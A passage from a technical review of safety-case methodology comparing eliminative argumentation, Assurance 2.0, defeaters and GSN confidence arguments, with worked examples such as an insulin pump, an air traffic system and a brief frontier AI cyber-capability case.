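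Eliminative argumentation keeps the notation but drops the conditions that make the ranks comparable. Its defeaters have no order, so one can be eliminated without first eliminating others, and the same scale applies to every kind of claim. Graydon gives the example of two doubts about a test report. The testers may have run the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second is so remote that some readers would find it absurd, but each counts as one defeater.

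The keypad example shows how misleading this can be. The team scores 4|6 because it cannot show that its users and conditions were typical, but its design review has no open doubts. Another team might resolve those two doubts yet be unable to show that its reviewers saw the current design or that its logs are accurate. It would also score 4|6, but every piece of its evidence would have an open doubt.

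An example from the 2015 report, which Graydon reproduces, illustrates the problem with numbers. A system is accepted as reliable if there is 99% certainty that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. Passing 4,603 random tests without a failure is enough, because a system that failed exactly once in a thousand uses would pass them all with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or about 0.01. The report divides the doubt into two defeaters, a failure in 4,100 tests and a failure in 503 additional ones. A team with results for only one of these groups has eliminated one defeater out of two, whichever group it is. But the 4,100 tests alone would give about 98% certainty, while the 503 alone would give about 40%.

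Goodenough and colleagues know that defeaters differ in importance. According to Graydon, they reply that a developer would not list trivial doubts just to gain credit for eliminating them. This deals with cheating, but two honest teams can also divide the same uncertainty differently, as the 2012 report points out. If its argument had been divided by the two paths through the small example program instead of by the program's four blocks, the same test would have eliminated one of two rebutting defeaters instead of three of four. The report concludes that people should not compare such scores directly.

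Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to turn the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts into the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve for representing uncertainty about a proportion. Calculated this way, eliminating eight doubts out of ten gives more confidence than eliminating four out of five. That would be reasonable if doubts were like repeated trials of the same experiment, but an old keypad design and an atypical group of users are different reasons for doubt.

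Graydon accepts that a count of open doubts could be useful. He asks researchers to show that it has some benefit and that the benefit outweighs the harm of misleading comparisons, and he knew of no study that had shown either. Until they do, he wants the measure renamed and readers told that nobody has validated it.

His objection does not apply to listing doubts. He even describes the 2011 confidence argument, which he helped to design, as an application of eliminative induction that assigns no numbers. One comparison between scores is also still valid. If a team works from a fixed list, eliminates one more doubt and reopens none, its position has not got worse. The team can therefore use the count to follow its own progress, at least until somebody adds a doubt to the list.

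### What ends a branch

Goodenough and colleagues expected people to worry about a regress. In the 2013 paper they accept that in principle anybody can keep raising doubts for ever, and they note that most people find this disturbing when they first meet the method. They end a branch when a claim or defeater is "sufficiently obvious that no further doubts are credible", and mark the place with a shaded circle in the map. Graydon reports that the 2015 version has two marks. On an inference rule, "OK" means the rule is a tautology and so has no undercutting defeaters. "Assumed OK" means raising another doubt seems unproductive.

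One rule about the small program is a tautology, namely that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This is true by definition, because an egregious error makes the program fail every time it runs the faulty statement. The rule needs no further support, much as the Tortoise's later premises contained no real doubt about the triangle. The next rule up, that a program has no egregious errors if none of its blocks do, has a defeater, because somebody may have overlooked a block. Formal proofs also leave room for doubt. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) raises doubts about claims, evidence and inferences in cases that use them.

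Few inferences in a safety case are tautologies, so most branches have to end in "assumed OK". The author of the case decides where, and a reviewer may disagree. Like the separate layout, the method therefore stops the regress by dropping the requirement that every assertion have an argument, and relies on human judgement instead. One advantage is that "assumed OK", unlike a missing ACP, shows that somebody made a decision, though not why.

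The method works less well for doubts that nobody has raised. Goodenough and colleagues compare defeaters to hazards, and say that a team can identify only as many of either as is reasonable and practicable. Diemert and colleagues write more frankly that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the supporting claims are enough with the question of whether the list is complete. They think this calls for a further argument that the team is unlikely to have missed anything relevant.

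Their example is a list of the ways a component can fail. To answer the doubt that this list is incomplete, an author might cite the experience of the people who compiled it and the systematic method they used. But experienced people can share a blind spot and a systematic method can have gaps, so this answer has defeaters of its own. Diemert and colleagues end the series of doubts by recording a residual doubt and telling the people responsible for the system about it. An answer like this also consists of claims about people and methods, which Hawkins and colleagues wanted to keep out of the safety argument. An author who defends every list this way may produce the kind of rambling argument that led to the separate layout.

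The three kinds of defeater give a team some help in looking for doubts. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński divided undercutting defeaters into three types, making five kinds in all, but their reviewer found this list less useful than searching freely.

Some doubts missing from an argument are discovered only after the system is in use, and Goodenough's 2015 slides list the ways to respond. Suppose a hospital reports a double dose caused by a bouncing key. The manufacturer can repair the keypad, restrict the pump's conditions of use, or show that the report is mistaken. It can also accept lower confidence by adding a defeater or reopening one it had eliminated. If key bounce was already an open doubt, Goodenough allows the manufacturer to leave the argument unchanged, because the hospital's report is consistent with it. The diagram would then stay the same even though the manufacturer now knows the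 problem is real. When evidence shows that a claim can fail, however, the 2012 report allows only two responses, repairing the system or narrowing the claim.

### Reports from practice

BlackBerry QNX used eliminative argumentation when it sought certification for its operating system in 2018. The company had prepared assurance cases for the same product in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016, using GSN and a Bayesian belief network, which calculates probabilities from linked uncertainties. These cases satisfied auditors for IEC 61508, a general safety standard, at the third of its four levels. From 2013 they also satisfied auditors for ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, at its strictest level.

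The company says that the new technique let its engineers doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and that it seems to make a case "more honest". It adds that anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified may not welcome this. These are the company's impressions of its own work. Auditors had accepted its cases before it adopted the technique, so another certificate would be little evidence that the technique made a difference.

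Diemert and colleagues give a more detailed account, which aims to show how confidence should change as new evidence arrives. It illustrates the method but does not evaluate it. Two of the four authors are from Critical Systems Labs, a company that helped to fund the work, and the other two, Goodenough and Weinstock, helped to create the method. Below a defeater, the person writing the argument places the evidence against it and a rule that assigns a level of confidence (unknown, low, moderate or high) to each combination of evidence. For a small sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that there is no defect, and adding a formal proof raises this to high.

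They apply the idea to part of a case based on their experience with an air traffic system that Raytheon Canada developed for Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code that identifies it to the software. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the display may show the altitude of one as the altitude of the other. The claim is that codes are unique except for tolerably short periods. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from elsewhere with a code already in use.

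The answer to this defeater is that the system detects the duplicate and somebody resolves it in time. Software tests, simulations and historical data support the claim about detection. The simulations have two defeaters of their own. The first is that the models may not represent the real system, and this remains open. The second is that the simulations may not cover a wide enough range of conditions. The simulation scripts come from real operations, which gives only low confidence that the range is wide enough. An analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise this confidence to high, but it is not yet available. The low confidence carries up through the argument, so the authors conclude that they cannot resolve the doubt about arriving aircraft with high confidence.

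A team that read this argument would know which missing document to ask for and which claim it would affect. The four levels also avoid Graydon's objection, because they are only ranked and nobody adds them up. But the rules that assign the levels are judgements by the people who write the case, and a reader can ask why a coverage analysis should raise confidence from low to high in one step. Diemert and colleagues allow undercutting defeaters against these rules, which brings back the question of where to stop. They also mention only two defeaters to the top claim and say that others exist.

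The paper doesn't compare the result with a GSN version or report any assessor's opinion of it. It also leaves open how to combine different degrees of confidence from several parts of an argument. Diemert's University of Victoria thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, addresses that problem with a language for passing degrees of belief up through an argument.

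## Assurance 2.0: conditions and doubts inside a deductive argument

Assurance 2.0, unlike eliminative argumentation, starts with a positive argument that a system is safe and uses doubts to test it. Its designers are Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, who rejected most ACPs in 2015. Their diagrams have no ACPs. Instead, an author attaches the conditions a reasoning step depends on, and any doubts about it, directly to that step.

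*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats the argument as an informal proof. Every claim must follow from the claims beneath it, called subclaims. Every branch must end in evidence, a stated assumption, a reference to another argument, or a doubt that the team making the case has knowingly accepted. A team led by the engineering company Honeywell has built Clarissa/ASCE, software that draws these arguments as diagrams and checks that the parts connect.

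### Five kinds of step

GSN lets authors connect claims however they like. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, to reduce what they call the "bewilderment of choice". Their papers do not discuss the insulin pump, but its argument could use all five:

| Step | What it does | Example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "Adequately safe" becomes "every credible hazard has a risk below a stated limit" | The precise wording covers everything that matters to patients |
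| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The code in the pump limits the dose because the source code does | The compiler preserves the behaviour of the source code |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over a list | Each of the five hazards has an acceptable risk | The list contains every credible hazard |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The pump's failure rate follows from the rates of its parts | The formula fits the way the parts fail |
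| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A report shows that the tests ran every branch of the dosing code | The testers used the released version |

A side-claim states a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. Together, the side-claim and the subclaims must imply the claim above. An author can support a side-claim with its own argument and evidence, or mark it as an assumption. Each step also has a written justification, which explains why the conclusion follows and may refer to a published method or a calculation.

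This solves a problem with Rushby's earlier advice to defend inferences with GSN justifications, which cannot have evidence beneath them. It also helps with Graydon's repair of the pump argument, in which a definition could be clear but too narrow. The author can defend the choice of definition in the side-claim of a concretion step.

Side-claims also largely answer the objection about hidden premises. In the separate layout, the claim that the hazard list is complete could end up outside the safety argument. As a side-claim, it stays in the argument, and the conclusion fails without it. Putting a claim in the wrong category also does less harm, because an author who writes a side-claim as an ordinary subclaim still has to show that it is true. In their December 2025 report on numerical confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby call the distinction between side-claims and subclaims "methodological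 rather than logical".

### Deduction in an uncertain world

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call for deductive steps in safety cases, although most steps are inductive. They argue that every step that falls short of deduction "harbors an anonymous doubt". If the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, something is missing, and they want authors to find it and write it down. The premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is also only reasonable or plausible, not certain. Where failure is a matter of chance, the claim can include the probability, such as "the pump fails less than once in a million hours". They call this style Natural Language Deductivism, a name that Trudy Govier coined as a criticism.

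The reply is sound, but adding the side-claim "these subclaims are sufficient" would make any step deductive and give a reviewer no useful information. The requirement is useful only if side-claims are specific, and the five kinds of step help by suggesting what each side-claim should be about.

The uncertainty also remains. For a decomposition over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such a team can still overlook a battery that overheats. The step from five hazards to a safe pump is now deductive, and the doubt lies in the evidence that the list is complete. This helps reviewers because they know where to look for the doubt, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

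### Weighing the evidence

Evidence usually enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about what the team measured, such as "the tests ran every branch of the dosing code". The second supports a claim about what the measurement means, such as "the dosing code has no unreachable parts".

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned damaged had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Nobody had measured the planes that were shot down, so the figures showed which parts could be hit without bringing down the plane. Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were no holes, although the figures had seemed to show that the fuselage needed it. Writing the measurement and its meaning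 as separate claims makes it easier to see this kind of gap between them.

Before evidence may support a claim, assessors have to judge its weight. High confidence in the claim is not enough, because people may have been confident before they saw the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how far the evidence should change someone's mind. One, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

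log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ],

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. If an expert's probability for the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure (using logarithms to base 10) is 0.26, which they consider lukewarm. Another, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ].

It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

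A clean test report can be weak or strong evidence that a pump's dose limit works, depending on what the tests cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump with a working limit would pass a set of tests with probability 0.99. If the tests rarely approach the limit, a pump with a faulty limit might pass with probability 0.9, and Good's measure is only 0.04. If the tests concentrate on the limit, the faulty pump might pass with probability 0.01, and the measure is about 2.

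Varied evidence also scores better on these measures. After one successful set of tests, another success is unsurprising and adds little, but a clean result from a different method, such as static analysis, may add more. Assessors can use real numbers, rough categories or just the questions behind the formulas. The formulas help organise their judgement, but assessors must still decide whether the evidence has enough weight.

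### Knowing when to stop

The stopping rule is indefeasibility, a term from epistemology. The evidence and justifications must be strong enough, and the team's answers to credible objections thorough enough, for the team to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. In eliminative argumentation, a branch ends when further doubts would not be credible. Under indefeasibility, a credible doubt can also remain if no answer to it would affect whether the regulator should accept the pump.

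Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt that stays in the finished case a *residual doubt*. For example, a system designed to survive one sensor failure might suffer two, even if that has rarely happened. The team has to show that the risk from such a doubt is below a threshold, where risk combines the likelihood of being wrong with the worst consequences. A doubt above the threshold is *significant*, and the team must remove or reduce it. A doubt just below the threshold is *minor*, but many minor doubts could add up to an unacceptable risk. A team might tolerate ten software warnings that a human reviewer has dismissed, but not a hundred. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Doubts are *negligible* if even a large number would not matter, such as warnings about coding style. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at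 the end.

A suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong can never count as a residual doubt. The team has to investigate it, because the consequences could be serious.

The rule's weakness is that nobody can measure indefeasibility. In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, that would disqualify every safety case. The workable version depends on whether the people judging the case feel confident, and they may all miss the same doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the assessment is human and very demanding, so they want people to examine a case from several perspectives.

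A paper led by researchers at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, proposes a more explicit test. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, assess each claim that has no further claims beneath it. They count the claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires four things:

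- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and the team has looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The team used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved the new ones.

If the knowledge is weaker, the team may still treat the claim as an assumption, provided someone can either enforce it or detect when it becomes false and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, and so is every claim that depends on it.

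Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. They suppose that good test evidence shows the tool matching experts who look at the same photographs. But experts may find more cracks on site than in photographs. This doubt is unresolved, so the top claim remains uncertain.

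The four criteria make it easier to see why someone accepted a claim, but applying them still takes judgement, since assessors can disagree about whether an interpretation is uncontroversial. The last two criteria, on sources and methods, concern whether to trust the evidence, which a confidence fragment about evidence would also cover. Hafver and colleagues handle these matters in a procedure outside the diagram, and they have not tested it on real cases.

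### Recording a doubt

Anyone who suspects a fault in an Assurance 2.0 argument can attach a defeater to the suspect claim, step or item of evidence. The defeater can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". In their 2024 report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues define a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Investigators then write a small argument for or against it, called a subcase. There are four ways to settle a defeater:

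| Status | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | A sound subcase shows that the doubt is justified | The team must revise the argument and perhaps the system |
| Refuted | A subcase shows that the doubt is false | The original argument stands |
| Addressed | The team has changed the argument or the system to deal with the doubt | The defeater remains only as a comment |
| Accepted as a residual risk | The doubt remains, but its risk is tolerable | The team records why it can live with the doubt |

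A refuted defeater can also stay in the diagram as a comment, so that a later reviewer with the same worry finds the answer.

The report gives rules for how a defeater affects the rest of the argument. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A step makes the claim above it true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true; otherwise that claim is unsupported. A false defeater has no effect, but an open or sustained one makes the claim it points to unsupported, however good the support from below. If it points to a step or to evidence, the claim directly above becomes unsupported. The claims higher up then become unsupported too, including the top claim.

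Every step counts as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick the steps they approve, but preferred defeaters because these record the reason for a disagreement. The drawback is that a step three reviewers have studied looks the same as one nobody has read. Readers of a separate safety argument face a similar uncertainty when an ACP is missing.

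Falsehood does not spread upwards in the same way, because a false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported but does not make it false. Suppose the pump can never give an overdose if its hardware limiter works. If the limiter does not work, the pump might still never give an overdose, because its software might be correct.

Hafver and colleagues object that Assurance 2.0 treats side-claims just like subclaims. Under their own rule, a claim is uncertain if its side-claim is uncertain or false, and otherwise has the same value as the argument supporting it. If "unsupported" and "uncertain" mean the same thing, the two rules differ only when the side-claim is true and the supporting argument is false. In that case, Hafver and colleagues call the claim false, while Bloomfield and colleagues call it unsupported. Calling it false is right when the subclaims are necessary for the claim, but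 not in cases like the hardware limiter.

### A doubt about a light

The 2024 report illustrates the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order. The side-claim is that there is nothing else to consider. All these claims are initially true.

Someone then attaches a defeater to the side-claim: these three checks are not enough, because parts that work now may soon fail. The subcase gives three possible reasons, one for each part, and any one of them would sustain the defeater. The electrician investigates only the bulb and finds that it is a long-lasting LED. The electrician records this with an *exact defeater*, a defeater that states the direct negation of its target. Working upwards gives the following results:

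| Claim | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb has a long life | True | The evidence shows that it is an LED |
| The bulb works now but will soon wear out | False | The exact defeater contradicts it |
| The switch works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The wiring works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The three checks are not enough (the defeater) | Unsupported | Nobody has shown any of its three reasons to be true |
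| There is nothing else to consider (the side-claim) | Unsupported | An unsettled defeater points to it |
| The light works | Unsupported | Its side-claim is unsupported |

The electrician has good evidence about the bulb, but the top claim is no longer supported. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a real concern and that the main argument should cover it. The revised argument would define a working light as one that works now and will keep working for a stated time, with a separate branch for each condition. The electrician could then mark the defeater as addressed.

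Suppose instead that the electrician keeps the original argument and shows that the switch and the wiring will last too. All three reasons for the defeater are now false. Under the published rules the defeater is still unsupported, because the falsity of supporting claims does not make the claim above them false, and so the top claim is unsupported as well. This result is awkward but logical, because ruling out three reasons for a doubt does not rule out a fourth, such as an unreliable power supply. To refute the defeater, the electrician would have to argue directly that the three checks are enough. The list of reasons for doubt may be incomplete, just as the list of the pump's hazards could be.

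The rules are just as strict when one ordinary defeater attacks another. By Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the main claim, even though they write that a well-supported second defeater refutes the first. The main claim recovers only if an exact defeater or contrary evidence makes the first defeater false, or if a person intervenes. Because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report lets a team that is satisfied with the answer leave the subcase unfinished, explain why, and manually mark the defeater as addressed.

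Answering one defeater with another can also be pointless. Suppose the claim is "the bulb works", the first defeater is "the bulb does not work", and the second is "it is not true that the bulb does not work". In classical logic the second defeater is equivalent to the original claim, so "we have achieved nothing", as Bloomfield and colleagues put it. Like the Tortoise's later premises, it enlarges the diagram without adding a new reason. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using a second defeater to dispute a particular claim in the subcase of the first, or to raise a different concern. "This bulb is an LED" follows this advice because it is a new fact that undermines one of the reasons for the doubt.

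In May 2024 the Clarissa/ASCE software did not yet support reasoning about false claims, so the paper's worked example shows how the rules are meant to work but does not test the tool.

### What stays outside the argument

Side-claims are fully part of the argument, but defeaters are less so. Bloomfield and colleagues describe them as more like "a critique or commentary" than part of the logic. Defeaters are active while people develop or examine the case, and the team has to settle all of them before the case is finished. The software can then hide them, partly to reduce clutter and partly because some people think evaluators should judge the finished argument independently. The authors quote their colleague Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate".

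An evaluator who sees only the finished argument is better off than one who receives a safety argument without its confidence argument, because the side-claims are still visible and no premise is missing. The evaluator does not see which objections the team considered or how it answered them, but each hidden defeater remains attached to the part it challenged, and anyone with the software can display it.

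Defeaters can also bring material into the main argument that other layouts would keep separate. In one example, a drone does not yet meet some requirements of a standard for unmanned aircraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby attach each unmet requirement to the main argument as a defeater. The claim that these defeaters challenge cannot be true until the developers have dealt with all of them. SCSC would put this material in a separate conformance argument.

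The largest body of material outside the diagram is what Bloomfield and Rushby call theories. A theory is an established body of knowledge, such as an account of what a software testing method can show, that justifies a type of reasoning step. Bloomfield and Rushby keep theories out of the argument because a large argument is hard to understand.

Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case that Tim is a safe driver rests on four points: he has met all the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing in his life that is likely to make him drive worse than usual. A sceptical father could ask why these four points are enough. A full answer would need statistics about young male drivers, which would overwhelm the argument about Tim.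 Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate theory of how safely young men drive. The argument would cite this theory, with side-claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim.

Much like a confidence fragment attached to an inference, the theory explains in a separate document why the supporting claims are enough. But the argument itself still states the conditions for relying on it. Many cases can also share one theory, so reviewers could approve it once and avoid much of the repetition that the 2011 templates produce. However, a mistake in a shared theory would affect every case that cites it, much as an error in the pump's dose table would affect three lines of evidence.

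Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence similarly. They want test results packaged with information about the software version, the test method and the oracle. Specialist tools would check the package before the argument cites it. Many of the statements about evidence that the 2011 method moves into a confidence argument would therefore also stay outside the main argument in Assurance 2.0.

### Numbers as a separate check

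Two sound arguments can deserve different degrees of confidence, for example if one rests on more thorough testing. Bloomfield and Rushby express this confidence as a probability, but calculate it only after the argument has passed the logical check and the team has looked for defeaters. The probability's main purpose is to help people decide where more evidence would be worth its cost.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier calculations either multiplied the confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Both gave strange results. By default, confidence in the top claim depended only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, so rearranging the steps in between made no difference. Deleting a branch raised confidence in the top claim, and any large argument made it very low. In their December 2025 report, they no longer recommend these calculations for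 general use.

The replacement method takes account of why a step has several subclaims. Claims about five hazards cover different dangers, and a failure in any one of them matters. Testing and static analysis may instead address the same danger in different ways, so together they can justify more confidence than either alone. The logical check cannot show this difference because it depends only on whether every subclaim is true. The replacement method also accounts for how far the subclaims depend on one another, which matters when several tests share one unchecked dose table.

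For evidence, confidence in the useful claim is its probability given the measured claim, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. For example, assessors might be 98% sure that a certain level of test coverage means there is no unreachable code, and 95% sure of the side-claim that the testers measured coverage on the code that actually runs. Their confidence that there is no unreachable code is then 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

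Hafver and colleagues take no position on the merits of the numerical methods, but they point out that a number does not show how much the person who chose it knew, and that this is lost as numbers pass up through the argument. They also warn against turning their own rule into a probability calculation, because the result could look more precise than the knowledge behind it justifies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. They cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were worried about the O-ring seals in cold weather. They still think that careful use of numbers can improve decisions. Graydon and Holloway found implausible results in all 12 of the earlier methods they examined. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the same counterexamples, though this is their assessment of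 their own design.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0, with the older calculations, to an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In a fragment of the argument with seven components, 95% confidence in the main claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 100 components, it would require about 99.95% in each. The authors doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events, but part of the difficulty comes from calculations that Bloomfield and Rushby have since replaced. The paper also proposes getting estimates from language models through the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting and combining the opinions of several experts. This could make the estimates easier to reproduce, though models with similar training may share the same errors. The authors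 would prioritise defeaters by how likely each one is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. They expect arguments from inability to become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable.

### The case about the case

The evaluators finish by writing a sentencing statement, which describes how they understand the system and its problems, how they assess the safety case, and whether they have decided to allow the system into use. Bloomfield and Rushby call this statement a "case about the case" or "metacase", which sounds very much like a confidence argument.

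The developers write a confidence argument to defend particular assertions, whereas the evaluators write the sentencing statement about the case as a whole. The evaluators need to understand why the system is supposed to be safe, and perhaps examine a few areas closely, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect them to repeat the developers' work or check every detail.

The statement can still be wrong. It may rest on a misunderstanding of the pump or on a poor hazard analysis, and a critic could ask for reasons to trust its reasoning. Assurance 2.0 does not require a second statement about the first. The series stops because the evaluators have the authority to decide, just as it stops with human review in the separate layout. A written statement has the advantage of preserving their reasons, so the next assessor does not have to start again.

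The regress causes less trouble within the argument. It ends, for an inference, with the side-claim, which should contain all remaining doubt about the step. For evidence and defeaters, people have to decide when they have done enough, as in eliminative argumentation.

But the main argument has no obvious place to explain why anyone should believe that the team has found all the important doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which people judge by the method's record and the care taken in using it, not by the number of hazards found. An answer like this would be about methods and people, as most of the material in a confidence argument is. It would also apply to the whole case, so it would make little sense to attach it to a single step. The sentencing statement is the natural place for it, but the evaluators would depend on the developers to describe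 how they searched. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues were still preparing their reports on how to search for defeaters and on the metacase.

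## Layouts that keep two arguments but join them

The Assurance 2.0 software can hide a settled defeater and show it again when a reader asks. Software could treat a whole confidence argument the same way. The team would write one connected body of reasoning, and each reader would choose how much of it to see. The confidence and safety arguments would then be separate only in how they are displayed, and the team would not have to hand over two documents.

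### A confidence argument at each step

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński designed a layout of this kind in 2015. They agreed with the 2011 proposal that readers should be able to distinguish the main argument from the reasons for trusting it, but also wanted readers to see both together at any step.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński extend the GSN justification, in which people usually write something general enough to fit any device's safety case, such as that arguing over hazards is an accepted way to show that a device is safe. They replace this general statement with a *rationale*, in which the writer has to explain why this strategy, with these premises, justifies this claim in this context. They want this detail because confidence depends on circumstances. For example, a test method that works well for one software module may be inadequate for another that runs several tasks at once.

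A rationale is also the root of a small confidence argument, so it can have claims and evidence beneath it, which an ordinary GSN justification cannot. To decide what belongs there, the authors return to Toulmin, who distinguished the backing for a warrant (the grounds for accepting it) from rebuttals (exceptional conditions in which the conclusion fails). A step is unsafe if its backing is false or if any rebuttal is true, so the local argument has to deal with both. In their example, the claim is that a software function works correctly, and the support is a set of module tests that cover the function's requirements. A reviewer might raise three doubts:

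- The testing process is unreliable, so the report may be wrong.
- This type of test may not be enough to show that the function works.
- Other tests, or the people operating the system, may have revealed errors that nobody fixed.

The person writing the argument answers each doubt with a claim under the rationale. The NOR-STA tool can then display the main argument, the confidence argument or both. A team may also keep an overall confidence case, for instance about its development process, and link its claims to the rationales they support.

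Putting a claim in the wrong part does little harm while both parts are on the screen, but a reader who hides one part may miss the claim. The third doubt in the example is about the software itself, since a function with a known, unfixed error does not work correctly. Hiding the confidence part also hides this doubt, which leaves the reader in much the same position as someone who received the safety argument without its confidence argument, except that the reader can restore the hidden part at once.

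The layout doesn't remove the regress either. The argument under a rationale also draws inferences, and Jarzębowicz and Wardziński give no rule for deciding whether those need rationales too. They observe that a team cannot normally demonstrate complete confidence, so somebody has to judge how much confidence each step needs. A step that deals with a critical hazard would need more than one that deals with a minor hazard, and the rationale could record the level required.

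### The infusion-pump review

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried the layout on the Open PCA infusion pump case, in the review that produced the 127 doubts. The case comes from Kansas State University and covers human error as well as software, hardware and mechanical failures. One reviewer worked down the argument from the top, one reasoning step at a time. For each doubt, the team would decide whether it was serious enough to need action, and then change the main argument, write a confidence argument, or do nothing. They planned for a second person to verify the review independently, but they report no result from that check.

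The five defeater types that were meant to guide the search proved too general to apply to particular claims, and they were hard to tell apart. For example, a situation in which a claim fails looks like evidence against the claim, but closer study may show that the inference rule was incomplete. The authors therefore sorted the doubts afterwards into a checklist of 13 more specific entries. The most common entry, with 22 doubts, was an inference rule that did not specify everything it required of the premises. Unreliable or faulty premises accounted for 20 doubts, unclear or unverifiable premises for 20, and missing premises for 14.

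These figures roughly indicate how many doubts a confidence argument could resolve. Judging by the descriptions, only two entries clearly call for reasons to trust something already in the argument: insufficiently justified inference rules (12 doubts) and unreliable or faulty premises (20). Together they account for about a quarter of the doubts. Most of the other entries describe something missing, wrong or unclear in the main argument, and the team would do better to fix those problems directly.

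The next step of the study fits this reading. The authors addressed some of the doubts by changing only the main argument, for example by refining its context, others with a confidence argument, and others with both. They don't say how many doubts fell into each group.

The draft's writers had intentionally left out some evidence and seldom explained their inference rules, so a finished case would probably have fewer gaps. One team designed the layout, did the review and judged the outcome, and nobody wrote the same material in another layout to compare the effort or the mistakes. The study shows that the layout has room for doubts about a large case. The improvements to the main argument came from the review, which a team could do just as well with ACPs or with no confidence argument.

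### Two tools in one standard

In the 2021 version of the GSN standard, SCSC added a notation for challenges alongside ACPs. A challenge gives a reason to doubt part of an argument.

Under the standard, an ACP's label may refer to a goal in another module, a paragraph of accompanying text, or a goal in the same argument. An author can therefore use ACPs and still keep safety and confidence claims in one module, although their name in the 2011 proposal suggests more separation.

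An author draws a challenge as a dashed arrow from a goal or an item of evidence to its target. The target can be any element or link, including another challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross on the target. If a later challenge defeats the first, the author crosses out the first and restores the target. When several goals support a claim together, the standard treats their support as one inference. An author who doubts that inference has to challenge the strategy that describes it, adding a strategy first if there isn't one.

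SCSC let experts judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of their examples, counter-evidence defeats one of three goals that support a higher goal, and the higher goal remains valid but has weaker support. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the higher claim would become unsupported. SCSC's GSN approach suits arguments whose parts overlap, but two experts may disagree about how far the same defeat spreads. SCSC suggest recording the reasons for the decision in the text accompanying the diagram.

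The standard does not rank the two tools or give rules for combining them. An author may challenge a link that already has an ACP, but the standard does not specify whether the reply belongs in the ACP's confidence argument or in a counter-challenge. It also does not specify whether a link still needs an ACP after the team has answered every challenge to it. SCSC acknowledge that the interaction between the new concepts is "not clearly addressed" and promise to deal with it in the next version.

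By definition, an ACP can mark a supporting link or a context link, but not the dashed arrow of a challenge. Someone who doubts that counter-evidence defeats a goal must therefore draw another challenge. So authors using GSN can put the reasons for trusting a claim in a second argument, but must keep the dispute about reasons against it in the first, at least while they are working on the case.

SCSC say authors can keep challenges from cluttering the finished case by hiding them with software, keeping them in an earlier version of the document, or moving them to a side-argument in its own module. A side-argument made of doubts and answers would contain much the same material as a confidence argument.

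### Risk, confidence and conformance

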